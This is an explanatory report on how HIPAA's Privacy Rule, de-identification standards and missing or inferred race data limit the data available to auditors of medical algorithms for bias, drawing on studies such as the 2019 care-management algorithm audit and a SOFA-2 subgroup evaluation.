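# Publishing Medical Data Under HIPAA and Access for Fairness Research

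## HIPAA and the audit of medical algorithms for bias

The Privacy Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a 1996 United States law, sets national limits on what hospitals, doctors and insurers may do with information about their patients. Many hospitals now run algorithms that score patients, for instance on their risk of getting worse during a stay, and staff use the scores to decide who needs attention. A bias audit tests whether an algorithm's scores, errors or effects differ between groups of patients in ways that matter for care. To run one, a researcher needs records of each patient's group, score and later outcome. The Privacy Rule controls how the institutions that hold these records may share them.

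*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of nonfederal US acute care hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Of the hospitals that used it, 80% got at least some of it from their records software vendor. An audit therefore often involves a hospital that holds the patients' histories, a company that built the algorithm, and a researcher who works for neither.

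### Whom the Privacy Rule binds

When Congress passed HIPAA, it gave itself three years to write a health privacy law and left the job to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) if it missed the deadline. Congress did miss it, so HHS published a draft in November 1999, received over 52,000 public comments, issued the Privacy Rule in December 2000 and modified it in August 2002. The latest amendments appeared on 19 November 2026 and take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office notice to Congress. According to Hellman (2026), in *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*, a note for the law firm Spencer Fane, the changes centre on patients' access to their own records and on sharing information to coordinate care.

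According to HHS guidance, HIPAA's rules bind only covered entities and their business associates, not everyone who holds health information. Covered entities are health plans, including public programmes such as Medicare; clearinghouses, which convert billing data from one format to another; and providers such as hospitals, doctors and pharmacies, if they send insurance claims or similar standard transactions electronically. Business associates are outside firms and people who handle patient information on a covered entity's behalf, for example to process claims or analyse data.

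The rule therefore does not apply to an academic with no tie to a covered entity, but it does apply to the hospital that the academic asks for records, which needs a legal basis for disclosing them. HIPAA usually affects fairness research at the point of disclosure, where the hospital bears the legal risk.

### Protected health information and data outside the rule

The rule covers protected health information (PHI). Information held by a covered entity or business associate is PHI if it concerns a person's health, care or payment for care, and also identifies the person or could reasonably be used to do so. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* gives several examples. A hospital bill is PHI because it links a name to a treatment. The names and addresses in a phone book are not PHI because the book contains no health information, but the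 same names on a list of a clinic's patients would be. An insurer's statement that its members are 45 years old on average is not PHI because nobody could identify a member from it.

The HIPAA Privacy Rule covers only identifiable health information, so it no longer applies to records that a hospital has de-identified by one of two methods. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 listed kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under expert determination, a qualified person documents that the risk of identification is "very small". The rule does not restrict the use or disclosure of records that meet either standard, so it allows the hospital to post them on the web.

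HHS concedes that both de-identification methods leave some risk that someone could link a record back to its patient. Even so, the Privacy Rule does not apply to de-identified records. HHS reasons that removing identifiers lowers the risk to patients enough for the data to be used in studies that compare treatments or assess policies. If a hospital works out whom one of its own de-identified records describes, however, that record becomes PHI again.

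### Direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers

*De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), a manual from the US standards agency NIST, defines a direct identifier as an attribute that can by itself single out a person in a given setting. A quasi-identifier typically fits many people and singles one out only in combination with other facts. The record below belongs to an invented patient.

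| Field | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Ruth Ellison | Direct identifier |
| Medical record number | 4471902 | Direct identifier |
| Date of birth | 9 March 1958 | Quasi-identifier |
| Sex | Female | Quasi-identifier |
| Race | Black | Quasi-identifier |
| Home ZIP code | 12345 | Quasi-identifier |
| Date of admission | 2 May 2024 | Quasi-identifier |
| Diagnosis | Heart failure | Neither |
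| Algorithm's score | Low | Neither |
| Seriously ill within a year | Yes | Neither |

Deleting the first two rows removes the name from a record, which data holders thought was enough for decades, but someone can still match the remaining rows against a list that has names, such as a voter roll with birth dates and ZIP codes. HHS cites estimates that the combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents. Replacing the full date with the year of birth, and the ZIP code with its first three digits, lowers that share to about 0.04%.

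HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers includes direct identifiers, such as names and record numbers, and some quasi-identifiers, such as birth dates, admission dates and any geography finer than a state, apart from the first three digits of most ZIP codes. It omits race and sex, which are also quasi-identifiers. Under Safe Harbor, Ruth Ellison's record would lose her name, record number, the day and month of both dates and the last two digits of her ZIP code, but it could still list her as Black and female.

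The label "neither" in the last three rows is a judgement that can be wrong. Garfinkel and colleagues report that the chief criticism of sorting fields this way is that the people sorting may miss a field that becomes identifying when joined to outside data, possibly data that did not exist when they made the decision. Heart failure is too common to identify a patient on its own, but a disease with only a handful of patients in the state might.

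### What a bias audit measures

Suppose a hospital's algorithm scores every patient as either high or low, and the hospital offers extra care to those who score high. A year later, an auditor checks which patients became seriously ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Scored high | 200 | 100 |
| Scored high and became ill | 120 | 80 |
| Scored low | 800 | 900 |
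| Scored low and became ill | 40 | 80 |
| Everyone who became ill | 160 | 160 |

The two groups are equally sick, with 160 people in each becoming ill. The missed-case rate is the share of those people whom the algorithm scored low and the hospital therefore never offered the extra care. It is 25% in group A (40 of 160) and 50% in group B (80 of 160), so a sick patient in group B was twice as likely to be missed. Ruth Ellison, who scored low and then fell ill, is one of the missed cases.

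Calibration is a different check. It tests whether patients with the same score turn out equally ill in both groups. Among patients who scored high, 60% of group A (120 of 200) and 80% of group B (80 of 100) became ill. Among those who scored low, the figures are 5% and about 9%. The algorithm is miscalibrated between the groups because the same score goes with worse health in group B, whose members had to be sicker to get a high score.

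The two measures agree in this example, but they can disagree. Imagine a group C, also of 1,000 patients, in which the scores are calibrated exactly as in group A, so 60% of high scorers and 5% of low scorers become ill. If 100 members of group C score high and 900 score low, then 60 of the high scorers and 45 of the low scorers become ill. The missed-case rate is 45 out of 105, about 43%, compared with 25% in group A, because group C is healthier overall and more of its illness falls among people with low scores. An audit would find a large gap between the groups if it reported only missed cases, but no gap if it reported only calibration.

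Auditors have used both kinds of measure. In *Access Denied*, a study of what auditors can learn from limited data, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) recall that the news organisation ProPublica compared rates of correct and false alarms between racial groups when it audited COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. (The missed-case rate is 100% minus the rate of correct alarms among people who had the outcome.) Obermeyer and colleagues used calibration to show racial bias in a healthcare algorithm. The right measure depends on what the score is for. Zaccour and colleagues treat the measures as a first diagnostic, to be read in context, and point out that any such measure is only as good as the dataset behind it.

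### Three reasons the records may be out of reach

Both calculations use the patient's group, the score and the outcome. If the group is race or sex, none of these fields is on HIPAA's list of identifiers. A hospital could remove everything on the list, as Safe Harbor requires, and still publish the data an auditor needs to fill in the table above.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested for gender bias in language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, using records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The records meet the Safe Harbor standard but still include each patient's gender, race, age and vital signs. The researchers ran the models themselves, so they did not need scores from the hospital. Someone auditing a commercial algorithm already in use at a hospital has to get its past scores, or the algorithm itself, from a party that has them.

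Outside auditors nonetheless report that they cannot get adequate data. Zaccour and colleagues describe auditors who work with small samples, data with missing fields or no individual records, and who get access mainly on terms set by the organisation they are auditing. Their examples come largely from criminal justice, welfare and online platforms, where HIPAA does not apply, so medical privacy law is probably not the only reason that auditors in medicine lack data.

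A researcher may lack a field because the law required its removal, the holder declined to share it, or nobody recorded it. The researcher may see the same empty column in all three cases.

Under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, publishers must remove geographic detail finer than a three-digit ZIP code and dates more specific than the year, but they can keep race and sex. An auditor therefore cannot use the data to compare neighbourhoods or to check whether a patient fell ill within thirty days of a score.

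A covered entity needs no legal ground to refuse a researcher's request for data. The Privacy Rule permits it to disclose PHI for a range of purposes but, as HHS explains, requires disclosure in only two situations: when patients ask for their own information, and when HHS is investigating or enforcing compliance. HIPAA also allows the holder to publish de-identified data but does not require it. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) adds that ethical, legal or institutional constraints may still apply to data that HIPAA no longer regulates. For example, the records used in *EQUITRIAGE* met the Safe Harbor standard, but the researchers still had to complete a training course and work under a data use agreement, a contract that specifies who may use the data and for what.

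A hospital's own staff are in a much better position than outside researchers to audit its algorithms, because the Privacy Rule lets a covered entity use PHI for its own quality assessment, which readily covers checking an algorithm's errors. Chang and colleagues found that among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 74% said they had evaluated at least some of their models for bias, and 57% said they had evaluated most or all of them. These figures are self-reported, come from a survey that about half of the invited hospitals completed, and don't measure the quality of the evaluations. Still, they suggest that in many hospitals someone has already examined the kind of records that outside researchers cannot get.

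Some of the information needed for an audit may be missing from the hospital's own records. A clerk may not have asked for a patient's race, the patient may have left the box blank, or the answer may have arrived long after the algorithm produced its score. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) studies how such reporting delays affect the measurement of disparities. A looser privacy law or a hospital more willing to share data would not help here, because someone still has to collect or estimate the missing information.

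A researcher may be denied patient data because HIPAA forbids the release or because the hospital refuses a release that HIPAA allows. The two reasons call for different remedies but are hard to tell apart in practice. HHS can impose civil penalties on a hospital that discloses PHI unlawfully, but the Privacy Rule has no penalty for turning a researcher away. A cautious hospital lawyer may therefore advise against a release that the rule would allow, and give HIPAA as the reason.

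## The data a bias audit needs

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), audited a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care management. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. Tools of this type scored about 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates at the time. The audit covered the algorithm's use at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The researchers had nearly every kind of record an auditor could want, so their study is useful for working out what each kind contributes.

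### The 2019 audit of a care-management algorithm

The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured. Race came from patients' self-reports in hospital records. For each patient and year, the researchers had the algorithm's score, insurance claims with costs, and the diagnoses, laboratory values and vital signs in the electronic health record. They also knew which data went into the algorithm and what its developers had trained it to predict.

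The hospital scored its patients once a year. It automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

At the same score, Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 White patients had. Judging by their test results, Black patients at a given score also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

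The researchers then simulated an algorithm without this disparity. They compared White patients just above the 97th-percentile cut-off with Black patients just below it. Whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, they swapped the two. They stopped when the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

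The disparity arose because the algorithm predicted cost. It used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and spending but not race, to forecast each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its forecasts were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' spending the following year was $5,147 and White patients' was $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' spending was $1,801 a year lower, so an accurate forecast of their spending understated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including transport, competing demands from work, distrust and discrimination. They took these from earlier research and did not test them on the hospital's data.

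### Removing one kind of record at a time

The table shows what the same researchers could have found if they had lacked one kind of record and kept the rest.

| Without | Findings that survive | Findings that disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Patients with the same score differ in health | Every comparison between Black and White patients |
| The algorithm's score | Black patients cost $1,801 less at equal illness | 4.8 against 3.8 conditions; 17.7% to 46.5% |
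| Costs | 4.8 against 3.8 conditions; 17.7% to 46.5% | The evidence that predicting cost caused the gap |
| Health outcomes | Equal costs at equal scores | The disparity itself |
| Dates, including the year | Average illness and cost of each group | Whether the score forecast what happened next |
| The link between insurance and clinical records | Equal costs at equal scores; Black patients sicker on average | The gap in health at a given score, and its cause |

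An auditor with only demographics and scores would probably have cleared the algorithm, because on those data it appears, if anything, to favour Black patients. Their average score was at the 52nd percentile, compared with the 50th for White patients, and they made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. The 17.7% looks low only when the auditor also has health records, which show that Black patients had 1.9 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 1.2.

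Adding costs to the data, but not health, would have strengthened the false conclusion that the algorithm is unbiased. The algorithm predicts cost, so an auditor would naturally check its scores against cost, and it passes that test. Diagnosis codes in insurance claims would let an auditor count illnesses, but the count would probably be low for the same people whose costs are low, because patients who see a doctor less often have fewer chances to have a diagnosis recorded.

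Without the vendor's scores, the researchers could still have trained their own algorithm to predict cost and shown that it selects few Black patients. They did run such an experiment, but alone it would have been weaker evidence about the commercial product. They name reliance on algorithms built by researchers as a limitation of earlier work on bias.

The loss of exact dates would have mattered less here than in many audits. The researchers compared each year's score, which came from the previous year's claims, with health and costs in the year of the score. That comparison needs only the year, which HIPAA's Safe Harbor method leaves in the data. An audit of an alarm meant to warn nurses hours before a patient gets worse would need much finer timing.

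The link between insurance and clinical records is easy to overlook because it isn't a column in the final table. Someone has to establish that a claim and a blood test belong to the same person, usually by name or record number. Safe Harbor removes both, so the holder must join the files before stripping the identifiers. If an insurer and a hospital each published a de-identified file, a researcher could only try to match them on quasi-identifiers such as age, sex and year of treatment.

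Once the holder has joined the files, the central comparison uses none of the identifiers on HIPAA's list. But the records the researchers used were still PHI. The researchers wrote that they could not publish the records for that reason, and released a synthetic copy instead.

### What each audit task requires

An auditor can detect a gap between groups from each patient's group, score and outcome alone, without the algorithm's code. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit for algorithms whose workings are secret. It uses patients' characteristics and outcomes, the algorithm's predictions, and a label showing which records come from the same person or hospital. The audit needs the label because patients at one hospital resemble each other, so a thousand records from one hospital provide less information than a thousand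 from many. In a dataset of 91,713 intensive care stays, the researchers could not compare Hispanic with White patients because the Hispanic patients were concentrated in the equivalent of about four hospitals.

To explain a gap, an auditor needs to know what the algorithm predicts and to have much more detail about each patient. Modenesi and colleagues point out that a racial gap can arise in two ways. Black patients may be concentrated among the kinds of patient for whom the algorithm errs regardless of race, or it may err differently for Black and White patients who are otherwise alike. They looked for both in the synthetic copy of the 2019 data, after converting the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. They used 148 facts about each patient's previous year, such as medications and laboratory tests, to group patients with similar health prospects into five sets.

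Both patterns appeared in the data. In one group, patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, the score underestimated illness for both Black and White patients. This group contained 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the White patients'. Within it, the score underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'. An auditor with only race, score and outcome would have seen one overall gap of 0.65 conditions and could not have separated the two patterns. Because the data are synthetic, these numbers describe the released file, not the hospital's patients.

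The explanation may also lie in how people use a score. Obermeyer and colleagues had enrolment records, so they could check whether doctors made up for the algorithm's error. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If staff had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If they had picked the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level, it would have been 26.9%.

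Testing a fix for a biased algorithm requires the algorithm's inputs, a better outcome to train on, and data from patients held out of training. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The algorithms differed only in what they predicted.

| Outcome the algorithm predicts | Black share of patients above the 97th percentile | Share of all costs from those patients |
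|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share, to 26.7%, but it identified somewhat fewer of the most expensive patients. That share is still far below the 46.5% from the swapping simulation. The simulation used each patient's actual illness in the year, which an algorithm can only predict, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of the disparity than as a target for a repaired algorithm.

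After the researchers contacted it, the manufacturer repeated their analysis on a larger group of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the algorithm to predict a mix of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. An outsider could not have done this alone, because it required the company's national data and its process for building the model.

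Auditors also need to check a repair on groups beyond the one that prompted it. In the synthetic data, Modenesi and colleagues found that a model predicting cost overestimated women's chronic conditions by 0.73 more than men's. A model predicting illness did not show this gap. An auditor whose file listed race but not sex would have missed the gap in the cost model.

All of these repair tests are retrospective, so they show which patients a new algorithm would have selected, but not whether those patients would have become healthier.

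Monitoring an algorithm after deployment requires a continuing supply of records: new scores, the care that followed, later outcomes, and the date and algorithm version for each score. A one-off file soon goes out of date, and results from elsewhere may not carry over. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled tests of prediction tools from Epic, a large vendor of health record software. The tools did worse in these tests than in Epic's own reports, and their performance varied widely across studies.

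The auditor needs to know who received extra care because that care can change the outcome. If the care keeps a high-scoring patient out of hospital, the record shows a high score and no admission, just as it would for a false alarm. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind before relying on their health measures.

*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit by UC Davis Health in California of its own algorithm, which predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits over the next year. The team used the system's health records and claims, and the university's ethics board exempted the study from review. The team tracks the algorithm's performance and changes in the patient population, and reports both to an oversight committee. It estimates that such evaluations require a part-time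 statistical analyst, even for an algorithm bought from a vendor.

The team had patients' home addresses, so it could rank their neighbourhoods by how healthy the living conditions were. Relative to their predicted risk, people in the least healthy quarter of neighbourhoods needed hospital care more often than people in the healthiest quarter.

Even with full access, the team had to drop 31,470 patients, 21.6% of the total, because their records lacked a score, gender, race or neighbourhood. Among the 114,311 who remained, only 415 were American Indian or Alaska Native, and eight of those had an emergency visit. The algorithm had flagged six of the eight (75%), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 97%, so the result is weak evidence of how well the algorithm serves this group.

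### A 2026 audit using shared hospital records

Some scores are public formulas, so an outside auditor doesn't need to ask a vendor for anything. SOFA-2, published in October 2025, rates the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24 and helps doctors judge how likely an intensive care patient is to die. Its developers tested it on more than 3 million admissions in nine countries but did not systematically check it across demographic groups.

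Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, used MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the hospital whose emergency records *EQUITRIAGE* used. They got access after they completed training in human-subjects research and the database's hosts approved them as users. They then calculated the SOFA-2 score themselves for 64,015 patients, using the worst readings from the first 24 hours in intensive care, and checked which patients died in intensive care or within six hours of leaving it. The records could support this timing without true calendar dates, because hours since admission do not reveal the day a patient arrived.

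The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the score separates patients who die from patients who survive. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance. It was 0.85 for patients aged 18 to 44 but 0.72 for those aged 75 and over. It was 0.73 for patients whose main language was not English, compared with 0.77 for English speakers. Among patients with a recorded race or ethnicity, no group's AUROC differed significantly from that of White patients.

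These records were enough to detect gaps but not to explain them. Ellen and colleagues suggest that the score may work less well in older patients because it leaves out their other illnesses and reduced physical reserves, or because families and doctors more often decide to withdraw life support. Their analysis did not account for these decisions. They also could not study how SOFA-2 affects care, because the stays took place between 2008 and 2022, before the score existed.

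Missing records seriously limit the finding on race. The hospital had no usable record of race or ethnicity for 14.3% of the patients, and 14.1% of that group died in intensive care, compared with 7.2% of all patients. SOFA-2 also underestimated these patients' risk of death. Ellen and colleagues warn that a fairness study that leaves out patients with missing data may exclude those at the highest risk.

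## Missing, late and inferred race and ethnicity

The gap in the SOFA-2 audit arose because the hospital itself lacked usable race data for those patients, so a looser privacy law would not have filled it. Nor would a looser law help when a patient's race is recorded late or incorrectly. When a hospital withholds a field for privacy, its own analysts can still see it, but when the data are missing, late or wrong, they have no better information than outsiders.

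The same problem occurs where HIPAA does not apply. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites health service records in Scotland, where poor ethnicity data hid a 68% higher risk of COVID-19 among White Gypsy/Travellers.

### Race that nobody recorded, or recorded wrongly

Health records alone can show how many patients have no recorded race or ethnicity, but a researcher needs a second source to find out which groups those patients belong to. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health*, linked the records of 5.86 million US primary care patients to the same people's census and survey answers. The practices had no race or ethnicity for 19.3% of these patients. The field was blank for 17.7% of patients who were White according to their census answers, compared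 with 35.2% of Asian patients and 39.1% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients.

Where the health record and the census data both had an answer, they disagreed for 8.0% of patients. The intake form probably explains many of the disagreements. About 125,350 patients were multiracial in the census data but had a single race in their health record, and 86% of them came from large practices that had recorded no multiracial patients. Other disagreements may not be errors. When Ouyang and colleagues compared the 2020 census with a Census Bureau survey from about the same time, the answers differed for 5.1% of people, so they do not treat the census answer as the truth.

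The source of the race data changed the measured gaps in health. With race taken from the health records, type 2 diabetes was 1.4 percentage points more common among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients than among White patients, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With race taken from the census data, the gap was 5.5 points. Part of the change came from White patients whose race the practices had left blank. Only 7.1% of them had a diabetes diagnosis, so counting them lowered the White rate.

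Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, trace such errors to how front-desk staff collect the data. Clerks sometimes infer a patient's race from a surname or appearance, and many find the question awkward to ask. One New York City health system had no race or ethnicity for 57.9% of its 2.5 million patients. When patients there entered their own race and ethnicity, 66.5% chose categories that differed from their record. Tsalidis and colleagues want hospitals to let patients report their own race, and to train staff to ask for it and explain why. They also want developers of medical AI to state how good their race data are. Hospitals and developers could do this under current privacy rules.

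The error rate for race data depends heavily on how strictly the researcher matches categories. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* compared children's records with the answers of 4,333 parents in three health systems. In the first stage of matching, 41% to 78% of records did not match the parent's answer, depending on the system. By the third stage, 12% to 21% did not match.

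### Race that arrives late

*Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* used records from more than 1,000 primary care practices across all 50 states. It included adults only if their race eventually reached a national registry, which left 5.3 million patients. For each patient, the researchers measured the time from when the registry could first have received the patient's race to when it did. Over 73% of patients had some delay, and more than half had a delay of at least 60 days.

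The researchers then repeated an assessment of 1.8 million patients for the first quarter of 2018, keeping each patient's health data as it stood that quarter and changing only how many patients had a known race. At the end of the quarter, race was known for 59% of them. The table shows each group's delay rate, calculated from the study's counts for all 5.3 million patients, and how much the earliest assessment understated two health measures. HbA1c is a blood test for diabetes.

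| Group | Patients whose race arrived late | HbA1c testing understated by | Hypertension understated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 75% | 5.3 points | 1.9 points |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 74% | 4.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Black | 73% | 5.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 72% | 3.6 points | 1.0 point |
| Hispanic | 67% | 5.6 points | 0.5 points |

The early figures were too low because patients with late race data were older, sicker and saw their doctors more often. Errors that are similar in two groups cancel when the groups are compared. The early assessment put Black and White testing rates about five points too low, but the gap between them was off by less than a tenth of a point. The gap in hypertension between White and Hispanic patients, however, was off by 1.3 points.

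The errors were larger in smaller places. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients. Three years later, when nearly everyone's race was known, the data for the same quarter showed a gap of more than five points. For single practices, 13% of the early estimates were wrong by more than ten points. Waiting three years removes nearly all of this error, but a hospital may have replaced an algorithm by the time it audits it.

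Delays varied with the practice's record software and how the practice sent data to the registry. Patients' reluctance to answer seemed to play little part. Privacy law did not hold up the data, since the researchers worked with PHI on secure servers under a waiver of the usual patient authorisation.

### Inferring race from a surname and an address

Data holders often estimate race and ethnicity when they are missing. A large Massachusetts insurer had self-reported race for only 19% of its members and inferred it for the other 81%, according to *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care*. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and address.

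Both parts come from the census. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) reports, for example, that 91% of people named Garcia are Hispanic. The bureau also publishes the racial make-up of each neighbourhood. For each group, BISG multiplies the group's share of people with the surname by its share of the neighbourhood, then divides by its share of the national population. Both of the first two shares reflect the group's national size, so without the division it would be counted twice. Finally, BISG scales the results to add up to 100%.

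Suppose a hospital has no record of Ruth Ellison's race. The surname and neighbourhood shares below are invented, and the national shares come from *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026).

| Group | People named Ellison | Her neighbourhood | United States | Surname × neighbourhood ÷ US | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 30% | 57.8% | 0.363 | 24.5% |
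| Black | 22% | 60% | 12.1% | 1.091 | 73.7% |
| Everyone else | 8% | 10% | 30.1% | 0.027 | 1.8% |

She is Black, but her surname alone suggests that she is White. Combining it with her address gives a 74% probability that she is Black. If she moved to a neighbourhood that was 90% White and 4% Black, the same calculation would give a 6% probability that she is Black and a 92% probability that she is White. BISG therefore tends to miss Black people who live in mostly White areas.

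The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. Dasanaike and Imai give a reason to doubt this. Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese Americans have different surnames and often live in different places, but the census tables group them all as "Asian".

Rare surnames are another problem for BISG. The Census Bureau's surname table covers about 90% of the population, and BISG can use only the address for everyone else. Dasanaike and Imai found that 16% to 18% of Asian voters in North Carolina and Florida had unlisted surnames, compared with 6% to 11% of White voters. They address this with a model that estimates race from the spelling of a person's full name. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, it cut the average error in a neighbourhood's estimated Hispanic share from 12.2 percentage points to 3.0.

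### How often the inference is right

An overall figure, such as the 15.1% error rate for Florida voters in *STRATA* (2025), hides large differences between groups. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, inferred race for 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own. They used a version of BISG that adds first names, and gave each voter the most probable label. Their counts yield these rates:

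| Self-reported group | Voters in the group who got the right label | Voters in the group labelled White | Voters with the label who belonged to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 91% | 86% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 13% | 74% |
| Black | 65% | 32% | 74% |
| Asian | 57% | 21% | 67% |
| Other | 13% | 41% | 20% |

Other published figures look better because they measure how well the method ranks people by probability, which is easier than assigning the right label. *Trends in medical debt in the United States by imputed borrower race* cites concordance statistics, which are equivalent to AUROC, of 0.95 for Hispanic people, 0.94 for Asian and Pacific Islander people, and 0.93 for both Black and White people. Someone with a 40% probability of being Black and a 55% probability of being White ranks above most White people on the probability of being Black, but is still labeled White. Even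 the ranking is poor for some groups. In the primary care data of *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, AUROC was 0.94 for Hispanic patients but 0.68 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

Recorded race is an imperfect alternative. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison with patients' own reports in which health records were correct for 70.9% of Black patients and 83.8% of Hispanic patients.

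### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

In the invented hospital described earlier, 160 people in each group became ill, and the algorithm missed some of them. Suppose an auditor has to infer the groups and mislabels 40 of the 160 ill people in each group as members of the other.

| Labels | Missed in "group A" | Missed in "group B" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 of 160 (25%) | 80 of 160 (50%) | 25 points |
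| Wrong at random | 50 of 160 (31%) | 70 of 160 (44%) | 12.5 points |
| Wrong by neighbourhood | 30 of 160 (19%) | 90 of 160 (56%) | 37.5 points |

Random errors halve the measured gap, because each labelled group is a mixture of both real ones. In the last row, the mislabelled members of group B live in well-off, mostly group A areas, and the algorithm missed only 10 of those 40. The mislabelled members of group A live in poorer areas, where it missed 20 of 40. The auditor mislabels as many people as before, but the gap looks 50% larger than it really is, because the labels partly measure neighbourhood.

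Xin and colleagues found both effects in real data. They matched the North Carolina voters to average car insurance prices for their ZIP code, age and sex. Prices averaged $2.66 a month more for self-reported Black voters than for self-reported White voters. The mixing of groups alone would have shrunk this gap to $1.71, but the gap measured with inferred race was $3.42. Inferred race slightly understated the gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters. People of the same age and sex in one ZIP code all have the same price in this dataset, so errors in inferred race that correlate with neighbourhood probably matter more here than they would for a blood test.

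An auditor can count each patient partly in every group, in proportion to the patient's estimated probability of belonging to it, rather than assign each patient to a single group. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* tested this method as a substitute for late race data. The method brought the groups' estimated rates closer to the final rates for all six health measures studied, but it significantly improved the estimated gaps between groups for only three.

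Statisticians have also tried to correct for the errors. Xin and colleagues describe two approaches. Kallus and colleagues calculate the full range of gaps consistent with the names and addresses, while McCartan and colleagues estimate a single corrected gap. To do so, McCartan and colleagues assume that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, place and other recorded characteristics. This assumption could fail in medicine if, for instance, staff treat patients differently because of their names.

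### Inference needs the fields that de-identification removes

BISG requires a surname and a home address, and a file that meets the Safe Harbor standard has neither, so an outside auditor cannot use BISG to fill in a blank race column. The data holder would have to run the inference before releasing the file and publish the probabilities. A very precise probability might narrow a record to a few combinations of surname and neighbourhood, so the holder would have reason to round it, but *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* reports that its results were sensitive to rounding.

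Linking to a better source also requires identifiers. The Census Bureau used Social Security numbers, names, birth dates and addresses to match patients with their census answers, then removed the direct identifiers before Ouyang and colleagues began their analysis.

### Race in medical images

Deleting the race column as an extra precaution does not remove information about race from medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans alone, which radiologists generally thought impossible. When tested on images from other datasets, the models reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on x-rays and 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans. The AUROC on mammograms was 0.81.

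The researchers could not find what the models were using to predict race. Body mass index predicted it barely better than chance (0.55), and neither diagnoses nor breast density did much better (0.61 at most). The models could still predict race when the researchers blurred the x-rays, added noise or, in most cases, showed them only a ninth of the image.

An algorithm that reads x-rays could therefore respond to race even if its developers never gave it a race field. An algorithm that can detect race may not use it in a diagnosis, but without the race column an auditor cannot check whether its errors differ by race.

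## Safe Harbor and its fixed list of identifiers

A hospital that deletes the race column before publishing records does more than Safe Harbor requires. The 18 identifiers listed in 45 CFR 164.514(b)(2) do not include race, ethnicity, sex or diagnosis. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online copy of the federal regulations, under *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. The hospital must remove the listed identifiers of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members, so a newborn's record cannot include the mother's name.

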